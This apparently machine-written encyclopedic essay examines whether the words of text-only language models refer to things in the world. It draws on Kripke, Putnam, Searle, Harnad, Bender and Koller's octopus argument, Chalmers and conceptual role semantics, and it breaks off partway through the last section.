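# Whether the words of text-trained language models refer to things in the world

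## What it is for a word to refer

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing, kind or property it stands for. "Barack Obama" refers to a man, "Kyoto" to a city, and "water" to a liquid. Philosophers of language have long asked what establishes this relation, since nothing in the sound or spelling of "Kyoto" ties it to a place in Japan. The question now also arises for language models, computer systems that produce text after training on very large amounts of human writing. A text-only model's training data contains no images, sensor readings or actions, so the model has had no contact with anything its words seem to name. When it produces the word "Kyoto", does the word refer to the city?

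The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant crawling over sand that happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill. Few people would say that the line refers to Churchill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* connects the case to Putnam's requirement that a term refers to an object only if an appropriate causal connection links the two. *Do Language Models’ Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) recasts the example with words. At a picnic, ants in the sand form a pattern that looks exactly like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment, a friend who is taking a logic class texts that sentence.

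The friend is wrong. Giuseppe Peano was a real mathematician, but Kurt Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete (roughly, that no usable set of axioms yields every truth about the whole numbers). The mistake is evidence that the friend's words refer, because a sentence can only be false about Peano if one of its words refers to him. The ants' pattern is neither true nor false, and a passer-by who reads it as a sentence is supplying the meaning.

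The two inscriptions have the same shape, so their form (the observable side of language, such as marks, sounds or character strings) cannot explain the difference. The question about models is whether the string "Peano", when a text-only model outputs it, refers to Peano regardless of whether anyone reads it, or is like the trail in the sand. "Word" here must mean only a concrete string that may or may not have a meaning, because otherwise saying that models produce words would already settle the question.

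### Four questions that run together

People easily confuse four questions when they argue about language models: whether the model's words refer, whether the model itself refers, whether its sentences have meaning, and whether it understands them. Answering one often leaves the others unanswered.

Semantic reference is what a word refers to as used on an occasion, whatever its producer had in mind. Speaker's reference is what a speaker intends to pick out by using the word. Whether a language model's words refer is a question about semantic reference, while whether the model itself refers is a question about speaker's reference. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the distinction its usual name in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977), but the standard example already appeared in his *Naming and Necessity*, the published text of lectures from 1970. Someone sees Jones in the distance,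 takes him for Smith, and remarks that Smith is raking the leaves. In a sense the speaker has referred to Jones, but the name "Smith" still refers to Smith. What a speaker means by a whole sentence can also differ from what the words mean. In an example from *Kripke on Donnellan*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, a speaker says that the cops are around the corner and means that it is time to leave.

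The distinction between speaker's reference and semantic reference makes room for the position, which would otherwise sound contradictory, that a model's words refer although the model, having no intentions, refers to nothing. Similarly, the name of the next town in a recorded railway announcement refers to that town, although the loudspeaker doesn't have the town in mind. Not everyone accepts the distinction, and Bianchi (2019) writes as a self-described "non-believer" in the paper *Speaker’s reference, semantic reference, and the Gricean project*.

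Meaning covers more than reference. "Santa Claus lives at the North Pole" is meaningful even though "Santa Claus" refers to no one. Mandelkern and Linzen say that nearly everyone takes meaning to require reference, which has to be a claim about language in general, not about each name. Some people dispute even the general claim. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists, among the replies to sceptics, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill's view that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, so a model could have meaning even if the question of reference remained unsettled.

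Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) take the other extreme position in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They distinguish the standing meaning of a word, which the conventions of a language give it, from what it means on a particular occasion. In English, "bat" can stand for a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment. They think the speaker's intention determines which one "A bat is stuck in the window" is about when somebody says it, and that models have no such intentions. If they are right that a model's words mean nothing, those words also refer to nothing, since a string has to mean something on an occasion to refer to anything on that occasion.

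Understanding is also different from reference, because it belongs to the system rather than to its words, and it comes in degrees. In a 2022 survey that *Agentic Large Language Models* cites, about half of the natural language processing researchers who responded agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. People often cite that figure in debates about meaning, but it doesn't show what the researchers thought about reference. Someone could consistently deny that such a model understands language and still hold that its words refer. Human speakers often refer to things they barely understand, and much of the modern theory of reference developed from attempts to account for that fact.

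### Descriptivism

Descriptivism, an older theory that goes back to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, requires more of speakers. It holds that a name refers to whatever fits the description its users associate with it. In the classical version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) sets it out, a speaker who uses a name must think of its bearer as the one and only F, for some description F, and the name refers to an object if and only if that object really is the one and only F. For someone who thinks of Cicero as the man who denounced Catiline, "Cicero" refers to whoever did the denouncing. Later descriptivists replaced the single description with a cluster of descriptions, some counting more than others, and held that the name refers to whatever satisfies most of the cluster.

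Descriptivism has much in its favor. If a friend says that Boris likes to party and the listener knows two Borises, the listener will naturally ask "Which one?", and the answer "the former prime minister" seems to settle whom the remark was about. Descriptivism also explains how "Hesperus is Phosphorus" could be news. Both names refer to Venus, but one is associated with a description of something visible in the evening and the other with something visible in the morning, and astronomers had to discover that a single object fits both descriptions.

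The theory looks unpromising for a text-only model. The model can supply plenty of descriptions to go with "Cicero", but they consist of more words, such as "Catiline", which need referents too. Kripke gives a human example, in which people know Einstein only as the discoverer of relativity and relativity only as Einstein's theory, so their descriptions are circular. Russell and some other descriptivists accepted that the chain of descriptions has to end in something more basic, such as pointing at a thing one can perceive, but a system that only takes in text has nothing to point at.

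### Too little information, or the wrong information

Kripke objects that ordinary speakers often fail the descriptivist test and still refer. Someone who knows no physics but has picked up the name "Richard Feynman" may only be able to say that he is "a physicist or something". That description fits thousands of people, and the speaker could not distinguish Feynman from Murray Gell-Mann, another leading physicist of the time. When this person asks who Feynman is, the question is still about Feynman, although classical descriptivism implies that the name as they use it refers to nobody in particular.

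In other cases the speaker does have a description that fits exactly one person, but it is the wrong person. The only thing many people know about Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke asks us to imagine that a man named Schmidt really wrote the proof, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. Schmidt is then the only person who fits the description. If descriptivism were true, these people would have been talking about Schmidt all along when they said "Gödel", and their claim that "Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" would be true. That seems plainly wrong, and it seems instead that they have been talking about Gödel and saying something false about him.

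Kripke also gives real cases of the same kind, so his argument does not rest on the fictional Schmidt story alone. Many people know Peano only as the discoverer of the axioms for the natural numbers that carry his name. Richard Dedekind apparently had them first, and Peano credited him in a footnote that readers ignored. When these people say "Peano", they are still talking about Peano, not Dedekind. Likewise, people who thought that Einstein's great achievement was inventing the atomic bomb were talking about Einstein, not whoever has the best claim to having invented it.

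Some descriptivists look for a better description. They might say that "Gödel" abbreviates "the man to whom most people attribute the proof". Kripke has two objections. First, public opinion may have corrected itself while the speaker still holds the outdated belief, and then the new description also picks out the wrong man. Second, if everybody used the name this way, nobody would have attributed the proof to anyone in the first place, because the name must already have a referent before people can use it to make the attribution.

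P. F. Strawson suggested that one speaker's reference may depend on another's, so that "Cicero" might mean "the man Jones calls Cicero". Kripke replies with the example of a speaker who learned the name from people discussing the Roman orator but wrongly remembers getting it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. The speaker's word still refers to the orator, because reference depends on where the name actually came from rather than where the speaker thinks it came from.

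Kripke allows, however, that descriptions sometimes fix reference. The London police used "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed certain murders, and the astronomer Le Verrier may have named Neptune, before anyone had seen it, as the planet that caused certain disturbances in the orbits of other planets. Kripke claims that such cases are unusual and mostly arise when someone is introducing a name.

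### Twin Earth, elms and beeches

Putnam reached a similar conclusion about words for kinds of stuff and kinds of thing. Philosophers often call the set of things such a word is true of its extension; the extension of "rabbit" is the set of rabbits. In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) challenged two assumptions that earlier theorists had held together: that knowing the meaning of a word is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state, and that a word's meaning determines its extension. Together, they imply that two people in the same psychological state must be using a word with the same extension.

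Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like ours. The liquid in its lakes and taps looks and tastes like water, and the English speakers there call it "water", but it is a different substance with a long chemical formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry, an Earth speaker, Oscar, and his double on Twin Earth could share every belief, feeling and passing thought about what they called "water". Still, Oscar's word was true of H2O and his double's was true of XYZ. Putnam concludes that "'meanings' just ain't in the head", since something outside the two speakers' heads must account for the difference in extension.

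Putnam holds that "water" on Earth already referred only to H2O in 1750, against the objection that it was then true of both H2O and XYZ and narrowed later. He argues from how people explain such a word. Someone points to a glass and says that this is water, and the word then applies to whatever is the same liquid as most of the stuff that speakers around them call "water". Finding out whether a new sample is the same liquid may take a great deal of science. On this account, an Earth speaker in 1750 who called XYZ "water" would have been mistaken, though nobody at the time could have discovered it.

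Putnam also gave a more everyday example. He said that he could not tell an elm from a beech, and that he had exactly the same concept of both, roughly that of a big deciduous tree. Yet his word "elm" was true of elms and his word "beech" was true of beeches. If he had pointed at an elm and called it a beech, he would have said something false. Unlike in the story about water in 1750, other people could have corrected him.

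Many people need the word "gold", because they wear it, sell it or argue about the gold standard, but only a few need to be able to test whether a ring is made of it. Everyone else relies on those few, an arrangement Putnam called the division of linguistic labour. Relying on others in this way is called deference, which means using a word to refer to whatever others in the community, such as experts, use it to refer to. Putnam thought philosophers had treated words too much like hammers, which one person can use alone, and not enough like steamships, which take a crew. Deference also works between two individuals. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a woman who overhears that a bat is stuck in the window, has no idea which sort of bat, and passes on the remark. The meaning of her report depends on what the first speaker meant, which she may not know.

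Externalism is the view that a word's reference depends partly on facts outside its user's mind. It is widely accepted, though the philosopher Sarah Sawyer exaggerates slightly when she says in the New Statesman (2025) that "We're all externalists now." In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998), Michael Devitt reports that many philosophers rejected the causal account of names precisely because it lets speakers be ignorant of what fixes the reference of their own words. But the Feynman and elm cases are hard to explain away, and anyone who denies that a model's word "elm" refers because the model lacks enough knowledge of elms must explain why Putnam's ignorance did not stop his word from referring.

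### How a name gets its referent and keeps it

On Kripke's account, a name usually refers to something because of the name's history, not because of descriptions in the speaker's head. Somebody first fixes the reference in what he calls an initial baptism, as when parents name a baby or an astronomer points at a star and names it. The name then spreads as the parents talk about the child to friends and the friends talk to others. Eventually someone far away who has never met the person, and cannot remember where the name came from, can use it to refer to that person. A word's causal-historical chain is the series of uses that links a present use to the event in which the word first got its referent. Kripke adds that each new user must intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they got it from, a condition that matters a good deal for machines.

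Kamp (2022), in *The Links of Causal Chains*, observes that whenever people use language to tell each other things, they also give each other examples of how the language works. A speaker can introduce a name explicitly ("that's Hans"), but usually just uses it in a sentence about its bearer, which is enough for a listener to pick it up. Speakers can pass on words for natural kinds in the same way. Somebody names a kind from samples, the word then applies to everything with the same inner structure as the samples (atomic number 79, for gold), and later speakers borrow the reference without knowing the structure.

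A causal chain linking a name to a thing is not always enough to make the name refer to that thing. Kripke notes that a chain may well run from present uses of "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, but children who use the name are probably not talking about the saint. He also imagines a teacher who tells a class that George Smith squared the circle, picking at random a name that happens to belong to the teacher's neighbour. The chain leads back to the neighbour, but Kripke says he is unsure whether the pupils now have a false belief about him. For reasons like these, he claimed to offer only a better picture than the descriptivists', not a theory with necessary and sufficient conditions.

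The picture also takes some reference for granted, since it relies on the idea of using a name with the same reference as before. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) makes a related objection about language models. A history of use may explain how a model's words connect to earlier human words, but reference seems to require more than a link back through the training data to an object.

### What a text-only model is

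A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, and pretraining sets them. Developers collect an enormous body of human writing and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the model would have given a higher probability to the token the human author wrote. After training on trillions of tokens, the model captures the statistical patterns of the collection. To generate text, it picks a next token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. Mount Kilimanjaro affects this process only through what people have written about it.

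Fine-tuning is further training that rewards certain outputs. Developers typically show the pretrained model examples of good answers, then reward outputs that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check for correctness. A pretrained model may continue a question with more questions, as an exam paper would, but after fine-tuning it tends to answer. Fine-tuning a text-only model still uses only text, although rewarding accuracy adds a standard other than what people are likely to write.

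Leading models of 2026 also learn from images, and they use tools to search the web, run programs and act on the results, so the text-only model is now a limiting case. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) treats combining text with vision or other sensory data as one way around the limits of text, but points out that such models' access to the world is still indirect, through representations that a task has shaped. The extra inputs also leave much of the vocabulary no more directly connected to the world than before. A photograph can show an elm but not inflation or the number seventeen, and a portrait of Peano connects a face with a name only because somebody wrote the caption.

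A text-only language model is a useful limiting case for philosophers because it lacks some of the things that human speakers nearly always have together. Someone who talks about elms has usually seen trees, has a few beliefs about elms, and lives among people who can tell elms from beeches. Philosophers can therefore say that the person's word refers without deciding which of these makes it refer. A text-only model has no perception, and whether it has beliefs is disputed, but the words it learned from have long histories of human use. If whoever produces a word must have perceptual contact for it to refer, the model's "elm" refers to nothing. If a history of use can be enough, the word may refer to elms, provided the model stands in the right relation to that history.

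## The octopus and other cases of learning from text alone

Philosophers asked what a machine could get from symbols alone long before large language models existed. The best-known case is the Chinese room, from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle imagined himself locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing, which he couldn't read, and rules in English for handing back certain Chinese symbols in response to others, based only on their shapes. The people outside think of one pile as a story, another as questions about it, and the symbols he hands back as answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese.

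Searle was attacking the idea that running the right program is enough for understanding. Researchers at Yale had written a program that answered questions about simple stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger had eaten it, and some people thought the program literally understood the stories. Searle argued that he could carry out any such program by hand and understand nothing. Critics replied that he would be only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system would understand. Searle answered that he could memorize the rules and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't know that any of the symbols had to do with hamburgers. Others suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, but Searle thought the camera's signals could reach him as more Chinese symbols. His argument therefore doesn't depend on what a system learned from,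 so if it works against a text-only model, it works just as well against one that learned from video.

Ten years later the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, gave an example that does depend on what information the learner has. Someone tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. This would be very hard for a person who already speaks another language, though people have deciphered ancient scripts using their own language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks it would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, because every definition would only lead to more meaningless symbols. The symbol grounding problem is how symbols could get a meaning that belongs to the system itself and is not, in Harnad's phrase, "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

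Harnad's own answer was that the most basic words get their meaning through the senses. Someone who can reliably tell horses from mules and donkeys by looking can connect the word "horse" to the animal. Once enough words have meaning in this way, others can be learned from descriptions. A person who has seen horses and stripes but never a zebra can learn what "zebra" means from a description such as "a horse with stripes". In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad says that ChatGPT lacks this direct sensorimotor connection between words and their referents.

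The dictionary is a closer match for a text-only model than the Chinese room is, but it doesn't show that the model's words fail to refer. Harnad compares the symbols in a computer to those in a book, which also get their meanings from people, yet the name "Peano" in a printed history of mathematics refers to Peano. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that language models get around the symbol grounding problem without solving it, because people supply whatever grounding is available. Someone could accept both arguments and still think that a model's words refer.

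### Bender and Koller's definitions

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied these worries to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) (2020). According to the essay *To Dissect an Octopus*, the paper grew out of a long argument on Twitter in 2018 and won an award at the field's main conference in 2020. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only to predict strings of text cannot learn meaning, even in principle. This claim depends heavily on how they define meaning.

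Bender and Koller define form as the observable side of language, including a signer's hand movements, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. If E is the set of expressions of a language and I is the set of communicative intents (the things people are trying to get across or get done by speaking), meaning is the relation M ⊆ E × I containing the pairs (e, i) in which people can use e to evoke i. One such pair would join "Open the window!" to a speaker's aim of getting a listener to open a particular window. To understand an expression is to recover i from e.

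Bender and Koller also recognize standing meaning, which an expression has by convention. In a language such as English, a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its standing meaning s. They leave open what standing meanings are, but require them to have interpretations, such as a way of testing a sentence for truth against a model of the world. Standing meaning therefore also connects language to things outside it.

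In a conversation, the speaker chooses an expression whose standing meaning suits their intent. The listener guesses that intent from the standing meaning and what they know about the speaker and the situation. For example, if someone says a photographer asked them to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to work out that this means posing with a hand inside the coat.

Defenders of conceptual role accounts, such as Piantadosi and Hill, locate meaning largely in relations among concepts, so they would reject these definitions. Bender and Koller reply that this leaves out what people mainly use language for, which is to convey intents about a world they share. Bender and Koller's definitions are a reasonable place to start for questions about reference, because on anyone's view reference is a relation to something outside language.

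### The octopus, the catapult and the bear

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are alone on separate desert islands and send each other messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus finds the cable and listens in. It knows no English at first and never sees either island, but it is extremely good at spotting statistical patterns. In time it can predict how B will answer A, and it notices that certain words appear in similar contexts. Bender and Koller say that it still couldn't pick out what a word refers to from several objects placed in front of it.

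The octopus gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It does well at first, because A and B mostly exchanged small talk about their daily lives, and a reply to small talk only has to fit the conversation so far.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions for building one, and asks how it went. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to, so it couldn't build the device even if it could work underwater. It may notice that B used to respond to messages about mangos and nails with "Cool idea, great job!", and send the same reply. A may well be satisfied, but Bender and Koller say this is only because A alone gives the reply its meaning.

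Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks B how to make a weapon out of them. They think the octopus couldn't give a useful answer, because that would require some inventiveness and connecting words to real sticks and a real bear, and the octopus has only old messages to draw on. A would then discover the deception, if A survived long enough.

The octopus lacks both a link between words and the world and the practical reasoning needed to fight off a bear. To isolate the link, Bender and Koller add a case about code. Suppose someone trains a language model on all the well-formed Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, without showing it what any program does when it runs, and then asks it to run a program and report the output. In a parallel case, a model learns from English text and a large set of photographs, with nothing to connect the photographs to the text,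 and then has to say how many dogs in a new picture are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that these tests are unfair because the training data leaves out the relation that the model would need to know.

Bender and Koller discuss a problem with the Java case. Real collections of code include unit tests, short pieces of code that state what a program should return for a given input. They concede that a system could learn something about the meaning of Java from these tests, but say its developer would first have to equip it to recognize and interpret them. It is hard to see why, since a line stating that the sum of 3 and 5 should be 8 is more text, and a model that learns to predict text gets practice at predicting the 8. The concession may not matter much for "coconut", though. Unlike a coconut, a program's output is often a string of characters, so it can appear in the training text.

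### The argument step by step

Bender and Koller don't number their premises, but the argument seems to go like this:

1. To learn the meanings of a language, a system needs training data with enough information to connect expressions to communicative intents, or at least to standing meanings.
2. Communicative intents and standing meanings both involve things outside language.
3. The training data of a text-only model contains only form.
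4. Form alone doesn't carry enough information to connect expressions to anything outside language.
5. So a text-only model cannot learn the meanings of a language.
6. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it, which requires having learned meanings.
7. So a text-only model cannot understand language.

Premise 3 limits the argument more than people often notice. Bender and Koller say it doesn't cover systems trained on reading comprehension questions, or on pairs of sentences labeled for whether one follows from the other, because the labels add something to the form. The same could be true of much fine-tuning. *Agentic Large Language Models* adds the case of a model that deletes a file and then can't open it. The octopus could only listen in on a cable, while this model gets some feedback from the world on its use of "delete" and "file". But most of that feedback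 arrives as text, and it changes the model itself only if developers use it in later training.

Most of the disagreement is over premise 4, that form doesn't carry enough information. The octopus story illustrates this premise but doesn't really argue for it. Bender and Koller tell us that the octopus has no idea what A means, which is what someone who doubted the premise would question. After all, A wrote about ropes and coconuts because the island had them. Bender and Koller accept that the patterns the octopus learns reflect the islanders' intents, but they think that working back from the patterns to the intents is hopeless.

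*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a "statistician octopus" that might manage part of it. Language models represent words as lists of numbers, called embeddings, which place words with similar uses close together. Models trained on images produce embeddings too, and the paper reports that the two kinds match well enough for a word's embedding to retrieve the right visual concept. An octopus with embeddings from another source could try many ways of matching them to the islanders' words until one fitted, without anyone telling it which word went with what. This octopus has more than text, so it is not a direct counterexample to premise 4. But it gives a reason to doubt Bender and Koller's view that the task is impossible with unlabeled photographs because nothing connects the pictures to the text.

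They also appeal to how children learn. Toddlers pick up a new word from an adult who is attending to the same object, but not from a speaker hidden behind a screen, and Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. These findings are good evidence that children need interaction with other people. They are less convincing as evidence about learning from form alone, because the Dutch children also saw pictures and still didn't learn. A system that learns from trillions of words also may not need the interaction that a toddler needs.

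### What the octopus was supposed to get wrong

Claiming that a text-only model cannot learn meaning is different from predicting how it will behave. Searle granted that the answers from his room were perfect. Bender and Koller, however, predict that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", and that the octopus will eventually use language differently from someone who understands it. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, also reads them as saying that harder questions would necessarily expose the octopus.

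Their reason is that people keep coming up with new things to say about a changing world, so an octopus that didn't know what the messages meant would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But that follows only if memorizing is the only alternative to understanding. A system might instead learn general patterns that also work for new messages, and the two sides disagree about whether that would amount to understanding.

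Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a text-only model that OpenAI released in 2019. When they entered only the plea for help, GPT-2 replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" They then wrote a short scene in which a man called Robinson asks the question and a survivalist starts to answer, and printed the first five continuations. One survivalist told Robinson to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. Another told him to put the sticks over his head, saying this would stop his heart, and a third offered only the hashtag "#YouCanDoIt". Of the other two, one recommended going back to civilization for a gun and the other recommended strapping the sticks to his chest. They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals". Four completions gave seven, six, ten and five, and another gave no number. Bender and Koller said that the sum was beyond GPT-2 and, they would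 argue, beyond any pure language model.

They were wrong about the sum. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in the same year as their paper, also learned only by predicting text, and it could add two-digit numbers almost without error. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports testing GPT-3 on a set of questions that the critic Gary Marcus had used to show that GPT-2 produced nonsense. GPT-3 answered all of them well when the prompt presented it as a clever physicist who answers correctly. Current chatbots also give sensible answers about the bear, typically advising the person not to run, to look as large as possible, and to use the sticks to keep the animal away.

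The chatbots' advice about the bear is fairly weak evidence against Bender and Koller. The web is full of guides to surviving bear attacks and now also has plenty of discussion of this exact question, while the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from. Many current chatbots have also learned from images and human ratings, so they are not pure language models in Bender and Koller's sense. Bender and Koller say that the amount of text makes no difference to their argument. That is fair for their claim about learning, but the amount makes a very large difference to their prediction, and GPT-2 may have done badly simply because it was a small, early model.

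Better support for the prediction comes from tests in which familiar phrases don't help. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 had to decode sentences written in a simple cipher. It succeeded 51 percent of the time when the answer was a likely English sentence, but only 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. People also read predictable text more easily, but a gap this large suggests that the model relied heavily on what people usually write. Newer models that reason step by step do much better, though the likelihood of the answer still affects their accuracy. A system could be erratic at decoding ciphers whether or not its words refer to anything, so these results have little to do with whether "bear" refers to bears.

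A model that passed every test wouldn't settle the claim about learning either. Bender and Koller discuss translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages, without translated examples. They say that if those systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. They could say the same about any other task a model did well. That makes the claim hard to refute by experiment, but it also means that GPT-2's failures did little to establish it.

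Others have often treated the two claims as one. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) criticizes researchers for citing Bender and Koller as having found a weakness in particular models. One paper used Bender and Koller's argument to motivate a new training technique, although a model trained that way would still learn from form alone. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) objects to using the octopus story as a test of understanding, arguing that it would share the serious drawbacks of Turing's original test, in which a machine passes if a human judge cannot tell its written answers from a person's.

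### What researchers in the field thought

In May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who work on language processing for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*. They asked whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of those who took a side, 51 percent agreed that it could. When the model could also learn from images or from sensors and actions, 67 percent agreed.

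Only 36 percent thought that text-only tests could measure how well a model understands language. So some respondents probably believed that a model could learn to understand language from text but that its answers to text questions wouldn't prove it had, a view that also distinguishes learning from behavior.

The 51 percent figure is less reliable than it looks. Michael and colleagues based their results on 327 people who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5 percent of those who qualified. Agreement was 61 percent in the United States but 31 percent in Europe, and 58 percent among men but 37 percent among women. Americans made up 58 percent of respondents but only about 35 percent of the members of the field's professional association, so agreement in a more representative sample might well have been below half. The survey also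 let respondents decide what "understand" meant.

There doesn't seem to be a later survey that repeats the question. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, got complete answers from 303 researchers in fields including linguistics and neuroscience, but asked them about intelligence instead. Respondents most often agreed on generalization, adaptability and reasoning as its criteria. The 2022 figures are therefore the best available, though they were collected before most researchers had used a system like ChatGPT.

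### From understanding to reference

Even if Bender and Koller are right that a text-only model can neither learn meanings nor understand language, it doesn't follow that its words refer to nothing. That conclusion requires the further premise that a word produced by a system refers only if the system itself has learned what connects the word to its referent.

This premise is much stronger than it may sound, and human speakers seem to violate it all the time. Bender and Koller stress that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. But Putnam couldn't pick out an elm from a row of elms and beeches, and his word "elm" still referred to elms. He did know that elms were trees and what trees looked like, so perhaps reference requires some smaller amount of contact with the world, which people have and the octopus lacks. The octopus story doesn't help explain how much contact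 is needed or why.

Bender and Koller's own definitions also leave room for the octopus's words to refer. Standing meanings belong to English, and "coconut" would have the same one if the octopus had never existed. The octopus doesn't know the relation between the word and that meaning. That leaves open whether the string it sends down the cable is the English word "coconut", with its usual standing meaning, or only looks like it, as a trail left by ants might. Bender and Koller clearly lean towards the second view, since they write that the octopus's messages don't make sense and that A merely makes sense of them, but they don't give a separate argument for it.

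### Thinking without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers challenges a broader idea behind these arguments, that a system without senses cannot think about the world at all. He sets out one version in two premises, that language models lack sensory capacities and that genuine thought requires them. He thinks the first may be false, since text input might count as a kind of sense, but he mainly argues against the second.

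Chalmers's counterexample is a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything or even form a mental image. In the eleventh century, Avicenna described a similar case, a man created floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, who would still be aware that he existed. That man has senses he isn't using, so Chalmers asks us to imagine an AI system with none. It begins by judging that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Such a system seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.

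Chalmers then looks for such a reason and doesn't find a convincing one. Some psychologists hold that all human concepts have a sensory basis, but the evidence is much better for "red" than for "two", and even if the theory were true of humans, it might not hold for other kinds of thinker. Putnam's arguments show that thinking about water requires some connection to the environment, but not that thinking about numbers does. Chalmers calls his case a brisk overview and allows that a deeper link between thought and the senses might still turn up. For arithmetic, at least, the burden of proof seems to be on those who believe in the link.

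Chalmers doubts that a pure thinker could think about Barack Obama or water, because it has no connection to either, though it could think of whatever is causing its present thoughts. He therefore also considers a "pure thinker/talker", which can take in and produce language but has no other senses. Once it receives sentences saying that Obama was president and comes from Hawaii, it can start to think about Obama, much as people do after reading about someone in a newspaper. Two identical thinker/talkers on Earth and Twin Earth would refer to different liquids by "water". A thinker/talker could not fully grasp "red", but Chalmers thinks that it could use the word with partial understanding by relying on other speakers.

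If this is right, lacking senses is not by itself a reason to deny that a system can refer to things in the world. But Chalmers doesn't claim that language models are thinker/talkers, and his example doesn't answer Bender and Koller's main argument. He stipulates that the thinker/talker understands the sentences it receives. It can learn who Obama is from "Obama was president" because it already knows what a president is. Bender and Koller deny that a system could acquire this kind of understanding by learning to predict text.

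## How much of meaning is fixed by relations among words

Text shows how words relate to one another: which words people use together, which sentences they treat as following from others, and which sentences they would never assert together. If such relations make up most of a word's meaning, a text-only model could learn most of that meaning. It would still be an open question whether the relations also determine what the word refers to.

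Conceptual role semantics is the view that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, for example from what someone who applies it would infer. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend a version of this view for language models. They object that Bender and Koller assume without argument that reference is the key to meaning. "Justice" and "wit" are meaningful, but it is hard to say what object either one stands for. Nobody has made an aphid-sized accordion and nobody could make a perpetual motion machine, yet people understand both phrases. San Francisco has no king, but it makes sense to say that if it had one, he would live in the Presidio, a grand old park in the city.

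"Justice" may well refer to something, such as a property of laws and actions, even if nobody can point at it. "Aphid-sized accordion" has no referent, but it is built from words that do, and someone who had never heard of aphids or accordions wouldn't understand it. So these examples add to the case of "Santa Claus", but they don't show that a whole language could be meaningful without reference.

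Piantadosi and Hill's more interesting example is the postage stamp. Everyone can picture a typical one, but a country could have stamps made of clear glass, stamps bigger than a house for very large packages, or stamps that exist only online. Intelligent ants might use a smell. People would recognize all of these as stamps, though they can't have considered them in advance, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the referents don't determine the concept. Roughly, in each case someone pays for the thing and it gets a letter delivered. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, the concept of a stamp changed too. They take a purer case, from physics, from the philosopher Ned Block. The equation *f = ma* relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them, and most people who use it could say little about what forces and masses ultimately are.

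On this view, a model that assigns high probability to the claim that people stick stamps on letters to have them delivered already has part of the concept of a stamp. Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can reveal conceptual roles because human conceptual roles produced the text, just as one can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. They also mention the surprising result that, in a physical system with many changing quantities, a recording of just one quantity over time is sometimes enough to reconstruct the geometry of the whole system's behavior. That is a good reason to distrust intuitions about what text leaves out. But a dripping tap and an electrical circuit could share the same geometry, so reconstructing it doesn't show which kind of system produced the recording.

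### Does the role determine the referent?

Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, which matters for some concepts and not for others. They grant that the octopus is missing something about coconuts, such as what they look like, and compare the octopus to people who don't know that water is H2O. They also say, more ambitiously, that the right relationships among concepts allow one to determine what a word refers to.

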